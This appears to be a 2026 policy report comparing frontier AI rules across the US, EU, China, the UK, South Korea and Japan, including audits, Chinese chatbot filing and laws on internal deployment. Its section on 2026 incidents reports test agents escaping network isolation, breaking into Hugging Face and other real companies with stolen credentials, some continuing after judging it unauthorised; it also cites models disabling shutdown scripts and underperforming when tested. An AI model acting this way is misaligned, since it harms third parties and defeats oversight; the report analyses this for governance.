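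The White House announced no means of enforcing the commitment. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the commitment a start. Duball describes it as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump continues to oppose. Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025. Several bills in Congress would go further than the commitment.

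The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed on them with the administration's AI task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. The dates below come from *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), and the last column lists what the public accounts do not specify.

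| Deadline | Commitment | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Its size, and whether it can stop a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The scope of the audit, who qualifies, when it ends and who sees the result |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Which controls, and how soon they must work |
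| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict the standards must be |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check compliance | What happens if the committee finds a failure |

### What the auditors will do

The audits may be the most useful part of the accord, but they are the least defined. One of the companies could hire an auditor on 30 December for a three-month investigation into whether its agents can escape from a test environment, with full access to its logs and staff. Another could hire one the same day for a two-day check that its safety policies exist and that a manager has signed them. Both would meet the deadline and could tell the public that they have an external auditor.

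*I audit tech companies for a living*, published by Federal News Network in November 2026, similarly argues that the accord needs rules for auditors, because without them those who do the job properly risk losing business to those who don't. The auditor who wrote it has a commercial interest in such rules, but the worry is reasonable. A developer chooses and pays its auditor, so it could easily prefer a cheap and lenient one.

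The Illinois law settles several of these questions, but its audits don't start until 2028. The accord could start audits at five of the same companies about a year earlier, or at all six if Nvidia also trains models large enough to count. That experience might help the auditing profession develop before the Illinois deadline.

Publication is especially important because nobody can impose a penalty under the accord. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues used companies' public disclosures to score 16 of them on the promises they had made in 2023. Researchers could do the same for the new accord only if the companies publish enough about their audits, standards and board reviews.

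A company that lied about its audit might still face legal trouble, because California's SB 53 forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk and general consumer law covers some other deceptive claims. But a company that openly missed the deadline or published very weak standards would probably break no law. The accord relies on the possibility that rivals and customers would think less of such a company, and that Trump would criticise it in public.

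In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, although it leaves other questions unanswered. One advantage of self-regulation is that companies can change a weak control within days, while Congress has spent years failing to agree on a federal AI law. Self-regulation works less well when a company can save money or time by doing the minimum on safety.

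### Fast, but hard to challenge

Federal officials acted much faster than a legislature could have. The executive order allowed 60 days to design a testing process, and the restrictions on GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days. Federal testers could examine a model before its public release, while California might only receive a report on the day of release. They may also know things about foreign hackers that no company or state official does. If a model had a serious and unexpected ability to attack computer networks, giving defenders a few weeks' head start could prevent damage.

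The system worked quickly partly because officials didn't have to justify themselves. OpenAI had no public standard to point to when it thought it had done enough testing, and no formal decision to appeal, since the White House maintains that it never made one. Anthropic received a formal order and might have challenged it in court, but a lawsuit would probably have taken longer than the negotiations, which ended the ban in under three weeks.

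This gives companies a reason to stay on good terms with the administration, which doesn't necessarily make their models safer. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether an official was holding up a dangerous model or favouring a politically friendly company. The government is also a major customer. Three days after the executive order, Trump signed a memorandum directing the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The NSA therefore judges how dangerous a model is while the national security agencies are trying to get access to it.

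The lack of legal force could matter more when a company refuses to cooperate. All the developers in these cases wanted good relations with Washington and ran hosted services they could restrict. A less cooperative company could skip the 30-day review and publish its model's weights immediately. The government might try another export control letter, but copies would already be abroad if it sent the letter after publication.

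## What do China, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Japan require?

China requires companies to pass a government review before they offer a generative AI service to the public, which neither the EU nor the US does. Officials mostly check what the service tells its users, and pay much less attention to whether the model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. South Korea has a binding safety law for the models trained with the most computing power, but has postponed most of its enforcement. The United Kingdom and Japan rely on companies' cooperation.

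| Country | What binds a frontier developer | What is only advice or a promise | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Assessment and filing before a public launch | Governance framework, emergency guidelines, companies' own safety policies | Cyberspace Administration of China |
| United Kingdom | No specific frontier duties | Testing agreements with the AI Security Institute | Nobody for frontier models; existing regulators for uses of AI |
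| South Korea | Risk management for models above 10^26 FLOP | Ministry guidelines | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| Japan | A general duty to cooperate, without a penalty | Government guidance | Nobody can impose a fine under the AI law |

### How a chatbot gets approved in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued its Interim Measures on generative AI in 2023. A company in Hangzhou that has trained a model and wants to offer it to the Chinese public as a chatbot would go through roughly the following process.

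1. The company checks whether it needs an assessment. The duty covers public services in China that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, as a general chatbot almost certainly could. An earlier draft covered every provider, but the CAC narrowed it after companies such as Baidu objected, according to the compliance vendor Tech Jacks Solutions.
2. It screens the training data. A 2023 draft of the technical requirements told companies to blacklist any source with more than 5% illegal or inappropriate content, according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*.
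3. It assesses the model, the data and its own safety measures. Its tools include sets of test questions and lists of forbidden keywords, which Tech Jacks Solutions says it must update every week.
4. It submits the assessment report with supporting documents, such as the test questions and the keyword list. These reports often run to more than 100 pages, according to a legal guide on Mondaq.
5. The local cyberspace office reviews the file. Officials often send an application back because its keywords don't cover enough, particularly on politics.
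6. The authorities publish the filing, according to the compliance guide ToolNavs, and the company can launch the chatbot.

As in the EU, the company produces most of the evidence itself, but a Chinese launch has to wait for officials.

The filing duty applies only when a company offers a service to the public, so a company could use a new model internally for months without filing. It is also unclear whether a company must file if it publishes a model's weights but runs no service with them. That could be a large gap, because leading Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models.

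### What the reviewers look for

To pass, a provider must show that its model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, respects people's rights, and is fair, transparent and reliable, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). A national standard from April 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, turns these aims into 31 risk categories. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, set out an earlier version of the requirements in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), which includes guidelines on how a model should answer questions about China's political system and history.

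The 2025 standard is officially a recommendation, but a company that ignored it would probably struggle to get its filing accepted, because the standard exists to support filing, testing and evaluation. Its stricter parts may be harder to enforce because Chinese developers compete fiercely and replace their models quickly (CSET, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025).

A chatbot that sometimes gives a forbidden account of Chinese history is much more likely to fail China's review than one that refuses every forbidden political question, even if the first is bad at hacking and the model behind the second could break into a hospital's network with the right tools.

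Content tests can catch some dangerous models, such as one that readily explains how to build a bomb. But they measure what a model will output for an ordinary user, and the model may be able to do far more for someone who removes its safeguards. Under TC260's 2024 requirements, providers also had to pay close attention to long-term risks, according to ETO AGORA's copy of the document, but that duty is much vaguer than a requirement to pass a test.

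Zhang and colleagues also conclude that Chinese rules mainly address content and security harms rather than catastrophes. They are hopeful that regulators could extend the rules to catastrophes, since the 2025 standard already contains numerical pass marks. That may be difficult, because an official can count unacceptable answers fairly easily, but finding out whether an agent could take over a network requires skilled testers and a lot of computing power.

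### China's documents on severe risks

The Chinese authorities do consider catastrophic risk. In February 2025 the government's national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. TC260 has also published a version of its governance framework every September since 2024, the latest under the CAC's guidance.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes several kinds of misbehaviour that have also worried Western researchers. Some models disabled scripts meant to shut them down. Others deliberately performed worse when they recognised a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 also warns that self-improving AI could develop faster than people can foresee or control, and devotes an appendix to managing the risks of agents.

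Wen Yuheng, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, explained in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that the framework is non-binding guidance, although regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. Developers therefore have some reason to follow it, but they can't know in advance which parts officials will care about. Its remedies can also be weak. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) welcomed the previous version's attention to the misuse of open-source models but found its countermeasures unsatisfying because they did little more than call for stronger assessment.

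Other measures also have little legal force on severe risks:

- **Cybersecurity Law.** Amendments from October 2025 mention monitoring and assessing AI risks. The law itself is binding, but the newsletter AI Safety in China found no new legal requirements in the AI clause.
- **Emergency guidelines.** TC260's guidelines of September 2025 sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. They are advice to providers and mention frontier risks only briefly.
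- **Testing.** In July 2026 the authorities were building a safety benchmark for AI models. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, describes it as a response to concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations.
- **Agents.** A major standards body published a 90-page report that covers 11 threats from agents and proposes eight new standards, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

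In China, several groups of legal scholars have drafted a comprehensive AI law. In 2025 the government still seemed to prefer narrower rules that it could issue faster, and AI Safety in China described a general law as possible but not urgent. This is perhaps partly because some influential experts think the worst risks are remote. AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it considered it unlikely in the near term.

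### DeepSeek's own policy

Some Chinese developers have promised more than the law requires. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, pledged to assess their models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a more specific policy. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), it covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The EU's Code of Practice, which DeepSeek has not signed, covers nearly the same four risks. DeepSeek's duties under EU law may have influenced the policy.

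DeepSeek sorts each unreleased model into a tier by comparing it with models that already exist. The details come from Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

| Tier | How capable the model is in a risk area | When DeepSeek may publish the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | After the usual safety assessments |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open-weight model, but below the frontier | After further risk analysis, strict safeguards and approval by an internal committee |
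| L3 | At the frontier or beyond | Only if the remaining risk is well below the company's red line, and the committee approves |

DeepSeek also tests models without the filters that it runs on its own servers, since these don't come with the downloaded weights.

The tiers depend on what competitors have released, which is a weakness. If a rival published a model that gave expert help with cyberattacks, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would fall into the lowest tier, even though it might be dangerous too. DeepSeek could reply that its model adds little danger when anyone can already download a better one. That argument is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer reasons this way, one reckless release weakens the safety standard for all of them.

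The committee has at least seven members, who come from DeepSeek's own teams, and it invites outside experts only when it thinks it needs them. Liu doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. No Chinese rule on frontier safety seems to require DeepSeek to keep its promise.

### The United Kingdom's unkept promise

British governments long preferred to regulate the uses of AI through existing regulators. In a 2022 policy paper, the government asked those regulators to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks" (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025). After ChatGPT appeared, the government hosted the first international AI Safety Summit in 2023 and set up the AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. It gave the institute no legal powers over developers.

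Before winning the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised to go further by introducing binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. A year later, Ritchie and colleagues wrote that the new government had not yet done so, and no such law appears to have passed by early December 2026.

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but British law doesn't specifically require it to assess its models for catastrophic risks, report dangerous incidents or protect model weights. EU law imposes duties of this kind on Google, and California law imposes weaker ones. People in Britain therefore benefit from these rules, but the British government can't enforce them.

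The UK's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. A developer gives it early access to a model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, and the institute's staff look for dangerous capabilities and ways around the safeguards. The developer decides what to do about the results. The institute can warn a company or the government about what it finds, but it can't demand access, insist on seeing a version without safeguards, or make a developer delay a release until the tests are finished. Its staff also run the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*, according to Bengio and colleagues.

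This arrangement let the institute start work in 2023, whereas the European Commission couldn't demand access to a model until August 2026. Companies may also be more open with testers who can't fine them. But, as with federal testing in the US, a developer can decline to take part, and even a cooperative one might withdraw when a rival is about to release a better model.

Ritchie and colleagues propose a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI development. They also admit that Britain has limited leverage, because it lacks America's direct influence over the industry and the EU's power to shape markets. A developer that disliked a strict British law might launch its products there late or not at all. That risk is a good reason to keep British rules close to those developers already follow in the EU, but it doesn't justify having no rules.

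### South Korea's law and its grace period

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* divides the law into three parts: transparency, safety requirements for frontier models, and broader governance duties.

The frontier duties in South Korea's AI Basic Act are in Article 32, which covers "high-performance" AI. The main test in the government's enforcement decree is 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training computation, the same figure as in California. The developer of a system above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results of this work to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Separate articles cover "high-impact" AI, which is used for sensitive purposes such as medical care. The Stimson Center's *South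 Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that one system could fall under both sets of duties.

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, according to Park (2026). That is tiny for a frontier developer, since a company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in that much in about 20 minutes.

A developer that neglected its risk assessment would apparently not face this fine immediately. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists defying a corrective order, refusing an inspection and failing to appoint a domestic representative among the reasons for a fine. The ministry would therefore first have to notice the problem and order the developer to correct it. Such an order could matter more than the fine, especially to a company that wants to keep selling to Korean customers, but a company willing to pay the fine could ignore the order at little cost.

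The ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, although it refused to suspend the duties themselves (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, says there are exceptions for serious social harm, such as loss of life or human rights violations. For now, the ministry will therefore enforce these preventive duties mainly after harm has occurred.

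Critics think this was the intention. IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes official documents that describe the aim as an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". It also notes that the government renamed the law's central oversight body the National AI Strategy Committee, which suggests more interest in economic growth than in oversight. A grace period is still reasonable for a new law that covers many small companies, but it is harder to justify for the few developers that can afford to train a model with 10^26 FLOP. Most of these developers already have safety teams and must comply with similar rules elsewhere.

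The Act also provides for an AI Safety Research Institute. If the ministry starts using its powers in 2027, South Korea could have both public testers and a regulator that can issue orders, though the fines would still be small.

### Japan's duty to cooperate

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and the law took full effect that September. It mostly concerns research, infrastructure, skills and the government's own planning. The prime minister heads a strategic headquarters that prepares a national AI plan.

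Companies have a duty to cooperate with the government's AI measures, but the Act sets no fine for refusing. The government can look into cases in which AI has violated people's rights and offer guidance and advice. The Act has no compute threshold and doesn't require developers to test models for dangerous capabilities or report incidents.

Suppose Japanese researchers discovered that a foreign company's model gave useful help with chemical weapons. The government could ask the company for information and advise it to improve the model's safeguards. Most large developers would probably respond, since they want good relations with an important market. If one refused, officials would have to find another law it had broken, such as a criminal statute.

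Japan also has an AI Safety Institute, founded in 2024, which publishes guidance on evaluation and red-teaming. Like its British counterpart, it has no power to make a developer hand over a model.

### One dangerous model in four countries

The four governments would have different powers if a company were about to launch a chatbot in all of their countries and its model, trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, could break into banks' networks by itself. Chinese officials could keep the chatbot off the market, but the standard tests might not reveal the danger. British testers would be more likely than Chinese officials to find it if the company had given them access to the model, but they couldn't stop the launch. The Japanese government could offer advice, and the South Korean ministry could order the company to improve its risk management, although the ministry would be unlikely to investigate before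 somebody had suffered serious harm.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and verifying compliance. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

China and Britain would need to make different changes to stop such a launch. Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks and to make frontier developers maintain safety policies. The CAC could add those tests to an existing filing process if it found people who could judge the results. Britain already employs such people, but Parliament would have to give someone the power to act on their findings.

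## Does the law reach a model before it is released?

A model can also do serious damage without being released. During 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got into the computer systems of several outside organisations. OpenAI never intended to release the model that carried out most of the best-known intrusion, so rules that begin at release would not have applied to it.

### Models at work inside the company

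Developers now use their models for much of their own work. In late 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reported that AI wrote about 90% of the company's code, and OpenAI wants a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Kwon and Casper. An internal agent can change code and start training runs, and it may be able to call on other AI systems with little human supervision. An employee's careless instructions could then cause unintended harm.

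An internal model may be a company's strongest, but no customers or journalists are there to notice when it misbehaves. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that in early 2026 the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones (cited in Pistillo, 2025, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, since updated).

Internal models also affect the public models they help to build. If an internal agent makes a mistake in the training code for its successor, the effects could reach customers months later, and nobody outside the company would know where they came from.

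### What the agents did in 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to May, when the company was training several research models that it didn't plan to release. In many of these experiments, OpenAI tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from one another, but the agents got around both restrictions. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a later security incident did not know how significant it was. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI's security team rebuilt the affected system, and the company restarted its cybersecurity tests.

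The agents had internet access again by 8 July. Over the next few days they got into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and then into Hugging Face. They were looking for solutions to ExploitGym, a hacking test with 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. At Hugging Face they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained limited private data and some of the company's credentials. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

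Hugging Face stopped the intrusion into its systems and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and disclosed its role on 21 July. Hugging Face therefore knew about the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were behind it. In a later update, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services.

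The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest dated from April. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment.

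- Claude Opus 4.7 got into a real company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It carried on after recognising that the company was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. It then used that company's credentials to go further into its infrastructure. It had considered that the internet might be real but talked itself out of the idea.
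- An internal research model broke into another company's application, and stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic found all three incidents by 24 July, notified the organisations from 27 July and published its account on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything. On 9 September the company disclosed a fourth case, from January, which it had missed in its first search. It has since searched 481 million transcripts without finding another, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

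Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because its models believed they were in a simulation. That seems mostly fair, although it doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 continued. The behaviour of OpenAI's agents is harder to excuse, because some of them noted that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised and did it anyway. Others refused to take part.

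Incidents have also occurred in government tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. In this case, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

### Did California's law require a report?

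SB 53 covers models in development, so being unreleased did not exempt OpenAI's research model. But the state concluded that the Hugging Face hack did not meet the law's threshold for a report. Nobody died or was injured, nobody stole a model's weights, and there has been no suggestion of damage close to $1 billion.

The closest category is a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents got round controls, and the company called the incident a "warning shot". The statute excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour, but ExploitGym was meant to measure hacking skill, not whether agents would escape from OpenAI's own environment. A stricter official might therefore have asked for a report, but would have had to show that the agents' behaviour amounted to deception. New York and Illinois use the same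 definition. If their officials read it as California's did, a similar hack in 2027 would not have to be reported there either, so the shorter 72-hour deadline would make no difference.

A reporting duty also works only if a company knows what its models have done, because the deadlines start when the company discovers an incident. OpenAI published its account two days after its security alert, well within California's 15 days, whereas Anthropic took months to find its January incident. Such a deadline gives a company no reason to search its records. Another company's report can prompt a search, as happened in July, which is a good argument for requiring companies to report even incidents that hurt nobody.

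SB 53 requires a large developer's safety framework to cover the risk that a model used internally circumvents oversight. The developer must also review its assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company. Kwon and Casper point out that the law doesn't define "extensively." If 20 researchers used a new model every day for a month, the company could call this an experiment or extensive use, and an official would have no rule for deciding which it was.

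California receives summaries of these assessments, by default every quarter, without the underlying test results. A hypothetical OpenAI summary from the end of June could have mentioned the warning signs from late May only if its writer knew about and understood them, and the leaders who handled the security incident in July apparently did not.

Internal models also change faster than this schedule. Kwon and Casper describe a system that passes an assessment in January, then is fine-tuned daily and gains new tools throughout February. By March it may be able to do much more, but the company does not have to update its disclosures between the quarterly summaries if it judges each change immaterial.

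### Does the EU's research exemption cover the tests?

In the EU, the dispute is about whether the law applies at all. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Küsters, of the think tank cep, therefore concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Hugging Face hack likely falls outside the Act's reporting rules.

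The Commission may disagree. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission could make at least three arguments.

**The tests reached the real world.** The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test. The Commission could argue that a test is no longer a laboratory test if the model breaks into real companies. The companies could reply that the Act defines real-world testing as a way of gathering data on how a system performs its intended purpose, and that an accidental escape doesn't fit this definition.

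OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July, and agents running on that model later copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. If the model was available in the EU by then, the exemption for activity before release does not seem to cover the copying. This argument is fairly strong, but it applies to only a small part of the incident, because the unreleased research model did most of the damage.

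The duty to assess systemic risks covers a model's whole life, including its development, under both the Act and the Code of Practice that the two companies signed. This helps the Commission most with models that the companies later released, and less with a research model that OpenAI never meant to put on the market and that may never have come under the Act.

If the Act does apply, so does the code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. Anthropic had identified its first three incidents by 24 July, so it would have had until 29 July to inform the AI Office, a day before it told the public.

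The Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). In October it sent them information requests about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said (Bot Mutiny). The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU. Formal investigations could open in December or slip to January, Stanciuc reports. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that officials were "currently assessing the replies".

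The hacks took place before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines, so the companies could argue that it cannot punish them. The timing would be less of an obstacle to investigating whether their safeguards are adequate now.

### When a company uses the model for its own work

Tests are only one part of a model's life before release. The Act's position on internal deployment is different, and there is a better case that it applies. Pistillo builds this case in steps:

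1. The Act applies to a provider that puts an AI system into service in the EU, and the definition of putting into service includes supplying a system "for own use".
2. For general-purpose models, the Act refers only to placing them on the market, which at first sight excludes internal ones.
3. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, closes most of this gap. If a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.
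4. An internal model needs tools and permissions to be useful, so a company will nearly always have built it into a system.

Under this reading, a company that gave staff in its Dublin office an unreleased coding agent would have to meet the Act's duties for the agent's underlying model. The Act might cover even an agent that ran only in California if staff in the EU used its output.

The best objection comes from the same recital. The duties should not apply to a model that a company uses for purely internal processes, if these are not essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A model that sorts the company's holiday requests would probably qualify. An agent that writes the code for a commercial chatbot, or trains its next version, is harder to describe as inessential to the product.

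A company might instead rely on Article 2(6), which exempts models and systems developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Pistillo thinks this exception is narrow and compares it with a similar one in the EU's chemicals law. That law treats research as scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year, while work to improve a product or scale up production is classified differently. By analogy, the exception would cover a small model trained to be deceptive so that researchers can study deception, but not a large model that speeds up commercial AI development.

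The analogy is imperfect because, as Pistillo acknowledges, some purely scientific projects are enormous, such as the Large Hadron Collider, and a method from basic research may later help to train a product. But excluding internal general-purpose models altogether would be odd, because the Act could then apply to a weak, specialised system that a company used internally but not to the company's most powerful model.

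Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that even the Act's testing exemption supports covering internal deployment. If the Act doesn't apply before a system goes into service, it presumably does apply afterwards, even when the only users are the company's own staff. But the same reasoning works against the Commission in the July case. Pistillo accepts that testing before internal deployment is arguably outside the Act, so if OpenAI had only trained and tested its research model, this argument would not bring the model under the law.

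### Computer crime and negligence

Older laws apply both before and after a model is released, because they depend on what happened to the victim. But proving a crime would be difficult, because it would require showing what a person knew or intended. The main US federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. California's computer-crime law requires the person to act knowingly, and Britain's Computer Misuse Act depends on what the person knew and intended.

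An AI agent can't be a defendant. OpenAI's staff told the agents to attack a test target, not Hugging Face, and there is no sign that anyone at the company knew about the intrusion at the time. Prosecutors would have a much better case if an engineer had watched it happen and let it continue. Victims can also sue under the federal statute, but they would have the same difficulty proving intent.

A negligence claim doesn't require intent. The claimant has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused a loss. OpenAI's findings would help the claimant. The company admits that it should have responded earlier to some warning signs. It also found that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, had it been running on these tests. AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026,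 prevents developers from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

A lawsuit would still face obstacles. American courts often limit negligence claims for purely financial losses, and people whose data leaked may struggle to prove that they lost anything. Hugging Face, the most obvious claimant, has been working with OpenAI on the response, and its chief executive publicly thanked OpenAI for the collaboration.

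Bot Mutiny's tracker of OpenAI's rogue agents lists a California class action over the Hugging Face incident. The California Attorney General has also filed a broader public nuisance suit. Either case could force OpenAI to hand over internal documents that no frontier law entitles the public to see. But the claimants might settle before a judge decides how carefully a developer has to contain its tests.

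The table shows how each body of law applies to the incidents, as of early December 2026.

| Law | Does it apply during testing? | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, but it requires reports only of very serious incidents | The state decided that the Hugging Face hack was below the threshold |
| New York and Illinois laws | Yes, with the same definition of an incident | Not yet in force |
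| EU AI Act | Disputed; the case is better for models already on the market | Information requests to both companies; formal investigations reportedly planned |
| US federal policy | No binding duty | Both companies promised internal monitoring and audits |
| Computer-crime laws | Yes, but prosecutors must prove intent or knowledge | Charges look unlikely on the known facts |
| Negligence and other general law | Yes | A class action over the Hugging Face hack and the California Attorney General's suit, both still without a ruling on what care a developer must take |

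### Should officials supervise research?

There are reasonable objections to extending the law further into the laboratory. A scientist who has to justify every experiment to an official will probably try fewer of them, and Kwon and Casper accept that a poorly drawn rule could discourage useful ones. They also accept that companies have legitimate trade secrets, which a regulator might leak. The burden could also fall on the wrong people. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who publish code and models alongside their papers may already have duties under the Act that they lack the time, budget and expertise to meet.

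The objection about academics is a good reason to write a narrow rule. Very few universities could train a model near the frontier, so a high compute threshold would exempt nearly all of them. Kwon and Casper also suggest basing duties on what a system does rather than on whether the company calls it research. The duties could depend on whether the company relies on the system's work, whether the system can reach sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. A simpler rule would apply the duties once a company has used a set amount of computation to run a model. Officials could check that more easily, but the rule would sometimes cover harmless systems and miss dangerous ones.

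Other industries have found ways to protect secrets during inspections. Kwon and Casper point out that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and that drug companies must submit trial protocols before testing a medicine on people. A rule on containment would also be less intrusive than a rule on what scientists may study. Laboratories that handle dangerous viruses must follow strict rules on airlocks and waste, but their researchers are still fairly free to choose their questions. An AI equivalent might cover how a company seals its test environments, whether it monitors the agents inside them, and who can stop a run.

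OpenAI has adopted rules of this kind for itself. It now monitors the written reasoning of its most capable models during all training and testing in which they use tools. When the system raises one of its most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. No frontier law specifically requires any of this. Such a requirement would not necessarily slow research overall, since OpenAI paused some of its training after the incident, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

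Verification is the harder problem. Companies keep detailed records of their tests, so an inspector could read a sample. But Anthropic overlooked one of its own incidents when it first searched 141,006 runs, and a small government office would miss some too. The office would be better at checking whether a company had monitoring in place than at finding every case of model misbehavior.

Officials also have to know which models exist, and they need a penalty that works before release. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. But the department would first have to learn that the developer had a model worth examining, and Kwon and Casper note that the bill's ban on deployment applies only when a model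 leaves the developer's custody. A company that used its best model only internally could ignore the bill for years, and officials might find out only if an employee told them or the model escaped.

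## How uneven is the lawmaking, and why?

American legislators write many bills on chatbots but few that would open a developer's unreleased models to inspection. States enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots and similar products in the first half of 2026, while only one state was close to enacting a full frontier law. The difference is real but smaller than it looks, because one frontier law can cover every leading developer, whereas a chatbot law directly protects only the people of one state.

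### Counting laws and bills

These figures come from New York University's Center on Technology Policy, which counts both bills and enacted laws. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, the center's director, Babwah Brennen (2026), found 109 state AI laws by 1 July, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. The 14 chatbot laws came from more than 100 bills. The frontier law was Illinois's, which the governor had not yet signed.

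The imbalance is new. In 2025, California and New York each enacted one law on companion chatbots and one on frontier models, and the bills that year were also fairly balanced. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), written for the Future of Privacy Forum, sorted 210 bills from 42 states by main subject. Chatbots made up 3.8% and frontier or foundation models (large general-purpose models) 2.9%, a difference of about two bills. Another 5.4% were classified as AI safety. Far more bills concerned government use of AI (14.6%), high-risk automated decisions (11.7%) or generative AI (10.9%).

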